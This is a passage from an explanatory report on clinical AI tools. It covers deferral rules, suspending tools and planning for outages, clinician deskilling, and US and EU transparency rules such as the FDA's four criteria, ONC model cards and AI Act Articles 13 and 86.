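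Good records make it less risky for a doctor to override a recommendation. Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, describes a framework published by Medical Protection, a British organisation that defends doctors against claims. One part of it covers documenting AI-assisted decisions. For the thyroid nodule, a useful entry would give the tool's output, the ultrasound features that pointed to a harmless cyst, what the doctor told the patient and when the patient should return for another scan. Hospitals and vendors have to keep records too, because one or the other usually holds the log of what the tool displayed. Berz argues that courts may draw adverse inferences against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information within its control.

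## Working without the tool: deferral, suspension and outages

Clinicians have no output to override when the tool defers a case to them, when the hospital has switched the tool off, or when it has broken down. The work then goes to the fallback process, which needs enough free staff who can still do it without the tool.

### When the tool hands over a case

Deferral rules take several forms. An input check catches missing, impossible or unreadable data, such as a body temperature of 3.7°C or a badly blurred X-ray. A check for unfamiliar cases compares each patient with the training data, and might hand over a child's scan if the model was trained on adults. An uncertainty limit hands over cases where the model's output is uncertain, such as those with scores between 0.3 and 0.7. Input checks are usually the most dependable, because they don't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

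A tool with an uncertainty limit decides only the cases it is surest about, so it makes fewer errors on them but leaves more cases for clinicians. *Answer or Defer?* (2026), a study of AI models that read brain scans, traces the formal version of this trade-off to Chow's "reject option". Engineers call the share of cases a tool decides its coverage.

*Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports how much accuracy two neural networks gained by deferring uncertain cases when classifying brain tumours on MRI. Each network classified every scan repeatedly, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and the uncertainty of the pooled answer indicated which scans were hard. Accuracy was 96.2% to 96.4% when the networks decided every case, and rose to about 98.0% on the remaining cases when they deferred the least certain 5%.

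Per 1,000 scans, that means about 37 errors at full coverage and 19 at 95% coverage. The 50 deferred scans therefore contain about 18 of the errors, so the networks would have been wrong on more than a third of them. Whether patients benefit depends on what happens to those 50. Let k be the coverage, e the tool's error rate on the cases it keeps, and h the clinicians' error rate on the deferred ones:

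overall error = k × e + (1 − k) × h

Suppose 5% of scans are deferred and the networks get 2% of the rest wrong. If clinicians get 15% of the deferred scans wrong, the overall error is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 15%, or about 2.7%, compared with 3.7% for the networks alone. If clinicians get 36% wrong, deferral does not reduce the overall error. Such a high error rate is possible because scans that are hard for a model are often hard for people too.

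Deferral can make clinicians perform worse. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. Perhaps some took the abstention as mild reassurance. A screen that displays "not assessed: read this scan in full" would be safer than a blank field, though the wording needs testing.

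Uncertainty limits are least reliable on cases unlike the training data, where hospitals need them most. The brain tumour study did not test unfamiliar or degraded images, and it presents its 95% setting only as a candidate. Models that handle both images and text can also be confident when they are wrong. *Answer or Defer?* cites audits on brain MRI in which such models' reported confidence averaged 0.82 to 0.97 on wrong answers, so a rule that deferred only cases below 0.8 would miss the typical error.

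A deferral limit that works at one hospital may fail at another, because differences in how common each disease is can shift the scores. *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (2026) recommends setting the limit only after validation on outside data, broken down by subgroup, and deferring any case outside the validated range. It adds that the usual statistical guarantees assume new cases resemble the ones used to set the limit, which is doubtful at a new site. *OmniMed-Jev* reports that abstention can harm patients with under-represented conditions even when overall calibration looks good.

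A more ambitious approach is to learn the deferral rule from the past performance of both the model and the clinicians. Google DeepMind (2023) announced an early example, CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which does not change the diagnostic model. CoDoC uses the model's scores, the clinicians' opinions and the confirmed diagnoses from past cases to find the score ranges in which the model was more reliable than the clinicians. It accepts the model's answer for new cases in those ranges and sends the rest to the clinicians.

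In a simulation on past cases from a UK breast screening programme, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual two readers with arbitration, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut the clinicians' workload by 66%. Its deferral rule depends on clinicians continuing to perform as well as they did in the cases it learned from.

*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) adds a third route. Its rule can let the AI decide, send the case to a clinician who sees the AI's output, or send it to a clinician who does not. It selects the route with the lowest expected loss, counting both errors and the clinician's time. The unguided route makes sense because wrong suggestions often mislead the people who read them.

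IDx-DR, later renamed LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and can clear patients by itself. The FDA authorised it in 2018. Staff in an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another screening in a year. It gives no result if the photographs are too poor. Sánchez reports that in the main trial, with 900 participants, the system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% without a specialist checking its readings in the clinic.

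Suppose 1,000 people attend and 100 have the disease. At those rates, the system refers 87 of the 100 and about 84 of the other 900. It clears the remaining 829, of whom about 13, or 1.5%, have the disease. No specialist sees those 13 until their next screening, unless their sight gets worse first. In return, specialists examine 171 people instead of 1,000. This trade-off is good where most patients would otherwise go unscreened, but worse where specialists already examine everybody.

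### Switching the tool off

Deferral deals with one case at a time, but sometimes the tool itself has become unsafe. The most detailed recent advice on what to do then is in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health policy institute. It records emerging practice, based on a workshop and discussions with hospitals, developers and regulators, but does not test whether that practice prevents harm. According to the paper, hospitals have no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when they use clinical AI.

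The white paper recommends that hospitals do most of the safety work before a tool goes live. The team deploying the tool should define safety measures and set limits for declining performance, errors and safety events. It should also plan how to pause or disable the tool and prepare a substitute workflow to continue care when it is offline. The team should name the people who review the monitoring results and the person accountable for final safety decisions. Even a vendor's product needs an internal technology owner. A separate governance team should oversee the deployment and, if possible, share no members with the deployment team. When staff change jobs, someone has to take over their duties.

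Joyce and colleagues leave each hospital to set its own limits. If the feed of laboratory results stops, or a software update doubles the number of alerts overnight, the hospital can pause the tool within minutes and investigate afterwards. Other problems take weeks to detect because the hospital must wait for the patients' final diagnoses.

The worked example from the first section shows why the slow signals are hard to interpret. Suppose the tool sees 1,000 patients a month and raises 187 alerts, of which 24 are usually correct. In a typical month, chance alone would move that 24 up or down by about 5, so a drop to 18 is weak evidence of a problem, but a drop to 12 would be hard to attribute to chance. A hospital might sensibly review the tool at 18 correct alerts and pause it at 12. This rule doesn't track missed patients, whom the hospital can count only by searching later records for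 the disease.

Hospitals shouldn't rely on clinicians to notice the decline. In the heart-sound trial that Neely describes, only one physician in eight volunteered that the tool had deteriorated. Patients are even less likely to notice because, as Joyce and colleagues point out, they often don't know a tool is involved. Joyce and colleagues suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for odd outputs, which can give early warning at little cost. Pooling results across hospitals can also help. The American College of Radiology collects outcome data on certain AI tools from many hospitals and can spot trends faster than a single hospital could.

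Incident reports are another source if they mention the AI. AHRQ advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reporting systems, define what counts as an AI-related event and train risk managers to recognise how AI may have contributed to harm or hidden its source. Duke Health has added an AI flag to its ordinary safety reports. When someone flags an event, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team join the tool's clinical and technical owners in investigating it, and serious events go to the governance leadership.

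Someone must be able to act at night, when a committee can't meet in time and the vendor may be in another time zone. One workable arrangement lets the senior clinician on duty immediately pause a tool on one ward, while the tool's named owner decides whether to stop it across the hospital and when to restart it. This makes pausing easier than restarting, which is appropriate if the fallback is safe. Where the fallback is weak, switching off a mediocre tool could harm more patients than leaving it on, and the owner should know whether this is the case before a problem arises.

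Short of turning the tool off, the hospital could restrict it to the scanners on which it still works or return to an earlier version of the model. It could also run the tool in silent mode, on live patients but with its outputs hidden from clinicians, to check that a repair has worked.

Staff need to know quickly when a tool fails or is suspended. The notice is best placed on the screen where they normally see the output, because an email will miss a locum who starts that evening. It should say when the problem began, what to do instead and which recent patients need another look.

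In England, hospitals also have to follow DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing clinical risk when an organisation deploys and uses health IT. A companion standard, DCB0129, covers manufacturers. The 2018 version of DCB0160 requires the hospital to appoint a Clinical Safety Officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management. The hospital must keep a hazard log of how the system could harm patients and what controls reduce each risk, and write a safety case before the system goes live. It then has to monitor safety incidents and reassess the risks when the system changes.

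The standard covers health IT in general and sets no accuracy limit for AI, but it requires a hospital to treat the loss of a tool as a hazard like any other. For an AI tool that reads images, the hazard log might list "tool unavailable for more than two hours", with delayed diagnosis as the harm and a reading rota as the control. The Clinical Safety Officer can then ask whether anyone has checked that the rota works.

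### When everything stops

An outage rarely affects only the AI tool. On 14 May 2021, criminals used ransomware to encrypt computers belonging to Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health services. The HSE switched off all its IT systems to contain the attack. Hospitals lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and the national imaging system, and many staff went back to pen and paper. According to a PwC review commissioned by the HSE, it took until 21 September to restore 99% of its applications.

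A hospital needs one plan for losing the AI tool and another for losing the systems around it. If only the AI tool is unavailable, radiologists can open the scans as usual but have more of them to read. If the surrounding systems are down, radiologists may have to read images on the scanner's own console and phone the results to the ward, so each scan takes longer while the number of scans per reader also goes up.

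The manual pathway should fit on one page that states who reads or assesses the patients, where they find the data, how they record the result and whom they call about an urgent finding. Staff must also know that an outage has begun. An outage is easy to notice with an image reader, but a warning tool can fail without anyone noticing. The example tool's 187 alerts a month come to about six a day, so if alerts arrive independently, a full day without any would occur by chance about once in 500 days. Calling the IT department after 24 hours without an alert would therefore cause few false alarms. A 12-hour limit would catch failures sooner but cause about two false alarms a week. Sending an invented patient through the system every hour would detect a failure sooner than either limit.

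Staff may also lack the capacity to cover for a failed tool. For example, a hospital might take 400 scans a day, with the tool clearing half and staff reading the other 200. If staff could read up to 260, they would have some slack on a normal day. But when the tool fails, all 400 scans need a human reader, and 140 go unread each day.

After a three-day outage, the backlog is 420 scans. If the hospital runs them through the restored tool, it clears 210, and staff can read the other 210 in three and a half days with their spare capacity of 60 a day. Recovery would be far slower if managers had used the tool to cut staff, so that those remaining could read only 210 scans a day.

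| | Staff can read 260 a day | Staff can read 210 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity on a normal day | 60 | 10 |
| Unread scans per day of outage | 140 | 190 |
| Backlog after three days | 420 | 570 |
| Left for staff after the tool clears half | 210 | 285 |
| Days needed to catch up | 3.5 | 28.5 |

Cutting daily capacity by 50 increases the backlog by about a third but makes the recovery take eight times as long. A hospital that cuts staff posts because the tool saves work loses the spare capacity that its fallback depends on. In the MASAI trial, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44%. A screening programme that reduced its staff to match would face nearly 80% more reading on the day the AI failed, unless it postponed appointments or used only one reader per mammogram.

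The tool normally picks out the scans that need no reader. During an outage nobody knows which those are, so staff have to use what they know about the patients to decide which 140 scans wait each day. If 90 of the 400 scans come from emergency patients and 110 from people with suspected cancer or another urgent problem, the readers can finish those 200 and 60 of the 200 routine scans, leaving 140 routine scans waiting. If 1 in 100 routine scans shows something serious and unexpected, a three-day outage delays about four such findings. The oldest routine scans should therefore move up the queue each day, and the hospital could postpone new routine scans or send some to readers elsewhere.

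When the tool returns, the hospital has to reconcile its paper and electronic records. Staff enter the paper results, match any temporary patient numbers to the right people and check that every scan has a report. They can also run the image reader on scans that people read unaided, as a second check, and ask a colleague to review any disagreements. Old alerts from a warning tool are less useful because a high score may no longer be relevant a few days later, so it is better to score patients on their current condition.

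### Whether staff can still do the work

The capacity example assumes that a radiologist reads as well without the tool as before the hospital bought it. The best-known evidence against this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some hospitals use AI that draws a box around possible growths on the live video.

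A 2025 study of four Polish centres measured how colonoscopies done without AI changed once AI was in routine use. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), the centres introduced the AI in late 2021 and then used it for some examinations and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged 28 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

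The unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences among patients and among doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the most worrying kind, about as often as before and slightly more cancers (8 versus 6), though the numbers are too small to support firm conclusions.

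Critics have offered other explanations for the fall. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London points out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find, or make clear whether the patients examined without AI were chosen at random.

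One difference between the groups weakens the critics' case. The earlier group had more women (62% against 55%), and adenomas are more common in men, so this imbalance should have raised the later detection rate. Something still made these doctors find adenomas less often. Whether they had lost a skill or had stopped looking as hard hardly matters to a hospital planning for outages, because the patient gets the same examination either way. The second explanation has a plausible mechanism, since Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when the AI was on.

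A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away, covering 5,013 examinations in all. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that needs no laboratory result.

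| Examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment, neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate beforehand. Individually, six doctors got worse, five got better and two stayed the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase (one did only 14), and the trial lasted long enough for trainees to improve with practice, which could hide a loss of skill.

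Pedersen and colleagues point to a difference in design that may explain why the two results differ. Their trial tested doctors after the AI had been permanently withdrawn, while the Polish study tested doctors who were still using it on other days. The effect may therefore wear off once doctors know they no longer have the AI. That would be reassuring for a hospital that gives up a tool, but less so for one facing an outage, which is closer to the situation in the Polish study because staff have used the tool recently and expect it back.

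*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, followed one centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over time, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. As with the Norwegian trainees, three years of practice may have masked some loss of skill.

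*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, a letter of February 2026, interprets the Japanese data less favourably. In the rooms without AI, doctors found significantly more of the larger adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. The study did not randomise patients, so the rooms may have differed in ways that matching did not account for. But if the letter is right, a simple count of adenomas is a poor measure of skill, with or without AI.

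Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 US Veterans Health Administration (VA) sites that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 sites that did not, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The VA has since decided to buy the devices for all its sites, which perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. A quarter of the doctors surveyed worried about relying on the AI too much, and the study's first author, Jason Dominitz, regards it as an open question whether using AI erodes doctors' skills.

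The Polish doctors' detection rate fell after the AI arrived even though they did nearly half of their examinations without it, so regular unaided practice may not be enough to preserve skill. If the VA did one colonoscopy in ten without AI, doctors would also miss an adenoma in roughly 1,000 patients a year that they would have found with it. A week-long outage across the whole network would affect about 4,600 examinations, and a six-percentage-point fall in detection would mean about 280 patients with a missed adenoma. On these figures, unaided days would cause more missed adenomas than they prevented unless outages were long or frequent. A better reason to keep the skill is that doctors need it every day to find what the tool misses.

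Testing clinicians' skills takes fewer resources than having them practice routinely without the tool. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* lists 14 recommendations from ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit that ranked the "AI diagnostic dilemma" as its leading safety concern. The recommendations include regular skill assessments, evaluations of how clinicians reason through a diagnosis, clear responsibility for oversight and training in how to report AI errors. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) similarly wants staff to learn when to rely on a tool, when to question it and how to intervene.

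Hospitals can't use detection rates from ordinary work to test one doctor. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall like the Polish one, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after, but the Polish doctors averaged only 34 each in the later period. Testing a doctor on a set of stored scans with confirmed diagnoses would take an afternoon, because the set can contain far more disease than a normal day's work. For colonoscopy, stored video can test whether doctors recognise a growth but not how well they steer the camera to find it.

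Some leaders think the worry about lost skills will pass. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) describes how Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, they rarely need to. The comparison holds only if the new technology is available when a complication happens. In the same article, Eric Poon, Duke Health's chief health information officer, says, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

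Working without the tool may be harder in the long run than in the first three months. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes accountants who lost an automated system after using it for more than a decade and had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. No study has followed clinicians for that long. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

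## What clinicians must be told about a tool

Even a clinician with strong unaided skills needs information about a tool to decide how much weight to give its output. If the ward tool from the first section gives a patient a score of 0.72, a doctor might ask what the tool is for, which patients' data it was trained on and how often its alerts are right. The answers are the same for every patient, so the vendor can write them down once, as disclosure about the tool. The doctor might also ask why this patient scored 0.72 rather than 0.2. That requires an explanation, which the software has to produce for each output.

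Some useful facts concern a single patient but don't explain how the model reached its score. For example, a screen can show that the tool used this morning's blood pressure but had no result for a blood test. The American and European rules mostly require disclosure about the tool itself, and much less about single outputs.

### The four US criteria

Under the 21st Century Cures Act, decision support software is exempt from US device regulation if it meets all four of these criteria:

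1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis, a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
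4. It enables that professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first criterion rules out every tool that reads scans, however much its vendor discloses. It also rules out some tools that read only the patient's record. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and it acknowledges a continuum between the two. One of its examples treats hourly pulse and blood oxygen readings as a pattern, so the ward tool, which collects data every hour, might fail on this criterion alone.

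### Reviewing the basis for a recommendation

The fourth criterion makes transparency a condition of exemption. In guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, the FDA recommends that vendors provide:

- the tool's purpose, intended users and intended patients
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have
- a plain-language description of how the vendor developed and validated the algorithm, covering the general method, the data and the results of validation studies
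- with each output, relevant facts about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs

The description of the data should let clinicians judge whether the data represent their own patients. The validation results should show any groups in which the tool's performance is untested or varies widely. These recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. The guidance is not binding, however, and a vendor may use another approach if clinicians can still review the basis for the output.

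One of the FDA's examples is a tool that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease. It identifies the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match the criteria for each treatment, and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. The tool passes the FDA's test, and a doctor could work through the same steps by hand using the guidelines.

The vendor of a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram discloses the tool's purpose, users and patients, and that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites, but this is not enough. Clinicians still can't tell which information the tool takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or how the cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. They also aren't told which variables most influenced the recommendation. Requiring that last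 item comes close to requiring an explanation of each output, though the FDA does not prescribe a method for producing one.

### Urgent decisions and single recommendations

Good documentation cannot exempt a tool meant for urgent decisions from device regulation. The FDA holds that software for a critical, time-sensitive task fails the fourth criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. It adds that time pressure increases automation bias, which can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the tool gave no prompt (an error of omission).

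The FDA contrasts two tools that predict cardiovascular events. The first predicts a patient's risk of future events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises in heart failure. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements against it. The second has the same functions but predicts an event in the next 24 hours, and it remains a device under active oversight. The two could have identical inputs and equally thorough documents, but they leave the doctor different amounts of time. A doctor discussing future risk can look up the studies, repeat the blood pressure reading and see the patient again next month, while a doctor who learns that a patient may have a heart attack by tomorrow has to act before then.

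The guidance gives no cut-off in hours or days for what counts as time-critical. The FDA treats a forecast of death within 90 days of a lung transplant as a planning aid, and a forecast of hospital admission for heart failure from daily readings as time-critical. A vendor whose tool predicts deterioration within a week would have to guess which category applies. The agency is clearer about alarms for life-threatening conditions such as stroke or sepsis, which it lists as devices. Device status can lead to an outside check before sale, but it doesn't give nurses more time at the bedside.

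The heart disease example also shows a change from the previous full edition of the guidance, published in September 2022. The FDA then held that a tool failed the third criterion if it gave one specific output, such as a single treatment or a risk score for one disease. Vendors who wanted the exemption therefore had a reason to pad their lists with options that no doctor would choose. The 2026 edition keeps this reading of the law, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets all the other criteria. For example, a tool may now recommend one particular antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

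Such a tool is still legally a device, and the FDA could resume enforcement by changing its policy. The concession also makes the fourth criterion more important, because a doctor who sees one treatment instead of a ranked list of five has no listed alternatives to compare it with and only the stated basis to go on.

### The US certification rule

A second US rule, which is about to end, has required disclosure whether or not a tool is a medical device. It applies to electronic health record software certified under a federal programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). Hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, developers that supply a predictive tool as part of certified software have had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed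 when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and funded the tool, its purpose and intended population, known risks, training data, validation and performance, and maintenance plans. Developers have also had to apply risk management to these tools.

ONC calls this the "AI model card" requirement, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026). A model card is a short, standardised summary of a tool, often compared to a food nutrition label. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that in December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the requirement, saying its clinical usefulness had not been shown. The proposal would have removed 34 of the 60 criteria in ONC's health IT certification programme.

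The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the model card requirement. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also lists the deletion of the duties to manage risk and to keep the cards and risk management practices up to date. According to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for a few provisions that take effect on 1 January. Developers therefore still have to supply the cards in early December.

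ONC gave three reasons for removing the model cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of those who commented on the cards opposed the removal, and that some replied that the real readers were the hospital teams that buy, govern and monitor AI tools. This is a good reply, because a card's contents are the same for every patient, so a doctor has little reason to open it twice, and a count of bedside views doesn't measure its value to a purchasing committee.

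ONC's reliance on the FDA doesn't work for exempt tools. A vendor still has to satisfy the fourth criterion to claim the exemption, so Nonalgorithmic goes slightly too far in concluding that the nondiscrimination rule is now the only federal minimum for these tools. But the vendor initially decides for itself whether its tool meets that criterion, and a hospital that wants all 31 attributes after December will have to write them into its contract.

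### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system must come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". The instructions must state the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and the foreseeable risks. They must also describe the human oversight measures, the maintenance the system needs and any changes the provider planned in advance.

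The provider must give performance figures for specific groups of patients, and information about input or training data, only "when appropriate". The instructions must describe the system's capacity to explain its outputs "where applicable", but the article does not expressly require the system to have that capacity. It also does not expressly require an on-screen warning that a particular patient's blood test is missing, which the FDA recommends for exempt tools.

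The instructions are addressed to the deployer, in practice the hospital. Article 13 leaves it up to the hospital to pass them on to ward staff, so a nurse might never see them. However, the hospital could hardly train the overseers that Article 26 requires without them.

Article 86 gives a person affected by an individual decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

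The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Most medical AI falls under Annex I, so a patient would usually have no claim if image-reading software missed their tumour. Annex III does include emergency triage systems and systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for healthcare services, so a patient whom a triage system placed too far down an emergency department's queue might have a claim. Even in those cases, the patient gets the explanation after the decision, so it can't help the clinician make it. A hospital could also describe the system's role in the decision without being able to say why the model gave that score.

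| Rule | About the tool | About a single output | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth criterion, for exempt software | Purpose, inputs, method, data, validation results | Missing or unexpected inputs and other relevant patient facts | Clinician |
| US certification rule, until 28 December 2026 | 31 source attributes | Nothing | Users of certified software |
| Article 13, for medical devices from August 2028 | Instructions for use | A description of any explanation feature | Hospital |
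| Article 86, for Annex III systems | Nothing beyond its role in the decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person |

### A filled-in model card

The *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), which the American Medical Association wrote with specialist doctors, teaches physicians to read a model card under five headings. The card below is an invented example for the ward tool from the first section. The questions in the last column mostly follow the guide's.

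| Heading | What the card states | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use and user | Flags adult ward patients who may have the disease. For nurses and doctors. Not for intensive care or pregnancy. The vendor considers the tool exempt from FDA regulation. | Do hourly data or urgent alerts make it a device? |
| Training and validation data | Trained on 180,000 admissions to three university hospitals, 2017–2021. Tested on 5,000 later admissions to one of them, 200 with the disease. Diagnoses taken from billing codes. | Has anyone tested it at an outside hospital? Do the billing codes match what doctors diagnosed? |
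| Risks and mitigation | Replaces a missing blood test with the average value. "No notable bias." | Does the screen show the replacement? What are the results for each patient group? |
| Effectiveness and performance | AUROC 0.80. Sensitivity 60%, specificity 83%, positive predictive value 13%. Past records only. | How common is the disease on our wards? Are there results from live use? |
| Workflow and monitoring | Alerts appear in the patient record. The vendor reviews performance once a year. | Who would notice a decline between reviews? What happens during downtime? |

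The AMA advises doctors to look further when a vendor claims "no notable biases" without subgroup results. Suppose the vendor then reveals that 20 of the 200 patients with the disease were on dialysis, and that the tool flagged 12 of them, a sensitivity of 60%, the same as for everyone else. With only 20 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 78%, compared with 53% to 67% for the full 200. The tool could miss most dialysis patients with the disease and still have produced this result by chance, so the test was too small to rule out a bias.

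The replacement of missing blood test results matters more at the bedside. Doctors often order a test because they are worried, so a patient without a result may be one whom nobody has yet assessed. If the tool fills the gap with an average value, that patient's score may look reassuring. The hospital can learn of this risk from the card, but a nurse would need a notice beside the score to know that a particular patient's result was filled in.

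FDA clearance generally means that the vendor has shown the tool to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The AMA warns that this route does not always involve clinical testing, and advises checking even cleared tools carefully.

### How complete disclosures are

Real cards and manuals often have larger gaps than this one. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology AI products sold in Europe. The documentation contained between 6.4% and 60.9% of the information on the study's checklist, with a median of 29.1%. It often omitted details of training data and warnings about using the product in different populations or medical settings.

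Transparency was no better for American devices. *Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) examined the public summaries of 1,012 devices, which scored an average of 3.3 out of 17 for transparency. Almost half of the summaries reported no clinical study, and more than half gave no performance figures.

Both studies counted only public information. Vendors may give more to a regulator, or to a customer who asks, so the low scores don't prove that the tests were never done. But with so little published, a hospital can't compare products properly before it contacts the vendors. The products studied were also regulated devices, whose makers have to prepare technical files anyway. Makers of exempt software face less outside pressure to document their products, and that pressure will fall further from 28 December.

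### How far documents can support a judgement

The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will rely on their own judgement. The assumption is reasonable for the kidney tool, which applies a published guideline to facts in the record. If the tool misreads a laboratory value, the doctor can see the mistake and correct the conclusion.

The documents for a statistical model let a doctor check that the inputs are correct and that the patient resembles those in the training data. The doctor can't check the calculation itself, because nobody can rework a model with hundreds of inputs at the bedside. The doctor has to rely on validation results instead of a reason for the particular output, and those results are averages. A nurse who has read the ward tool's card knows that 13% of its alerts are right, but this doesn't help her tell which ones. She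 has to examine each patient, and at three minutes each, the 187 alerts per 1,000 patients would take more than nine hours.

Defenders of disclosure can answer that doctors already use blood tests whose chemistry few of them could describe, because they know roughly how often the tests mislead and read the results alongside everything else. The comparison is fair but incomplete. A hospital laboratory also runs control samples to check that its analysers still give correct results on site, whereas a model card describes the tool's performance on patients elsewhere. The card also covers only one version of the model, so retraining can make it out of date.

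Knowing a tool's general weaknesses may not protect a doctor from a particular error. In Qazi's first trial, planted errors lowered the scores even of doctors who had received 20 hours of teaching. The trial did not test model cards, but a card is a much weaker intervention than that training. Toro-Tobon and colleagues' objection also applies here, because making a document available to doctors makes it easier to blame them for errors that reading it would not have revealed.

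Disclosure is more useful before purchase, when a committee has time to read it and can still refuse the tool, and afterwards, when the hospital can check the tool against what was promised. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require disclosure of the 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every model update, and to keep records of overridden alerts and reversed outputs. It cites Medicare's pilot of AI for deciding whether to approve payment for treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, but 84% were approved after human clinical review, so the reviewers reversed more than half of the cases that the AI had not approved. The discrepancy came to light because someone had recorded both decisions, and the same record-keeping works for diagnostic tools, though these decisions were about payment.

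The hospital should check the ward tool against its promised sensitivity of 60%. If the hospital has 40 patients with the disease in the first month and the tool flags 18 of them, its local sensitivity is 45%. That shortfall could still, though only barely, be due to chance. If the same rate continues for three months, with 54 of 120 patients flagged, chance is an unlikely explanation and the hospital has good grounds to raise the shortfall with the vendor.

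## Explanations of individual outputs: how they are made and whether they help

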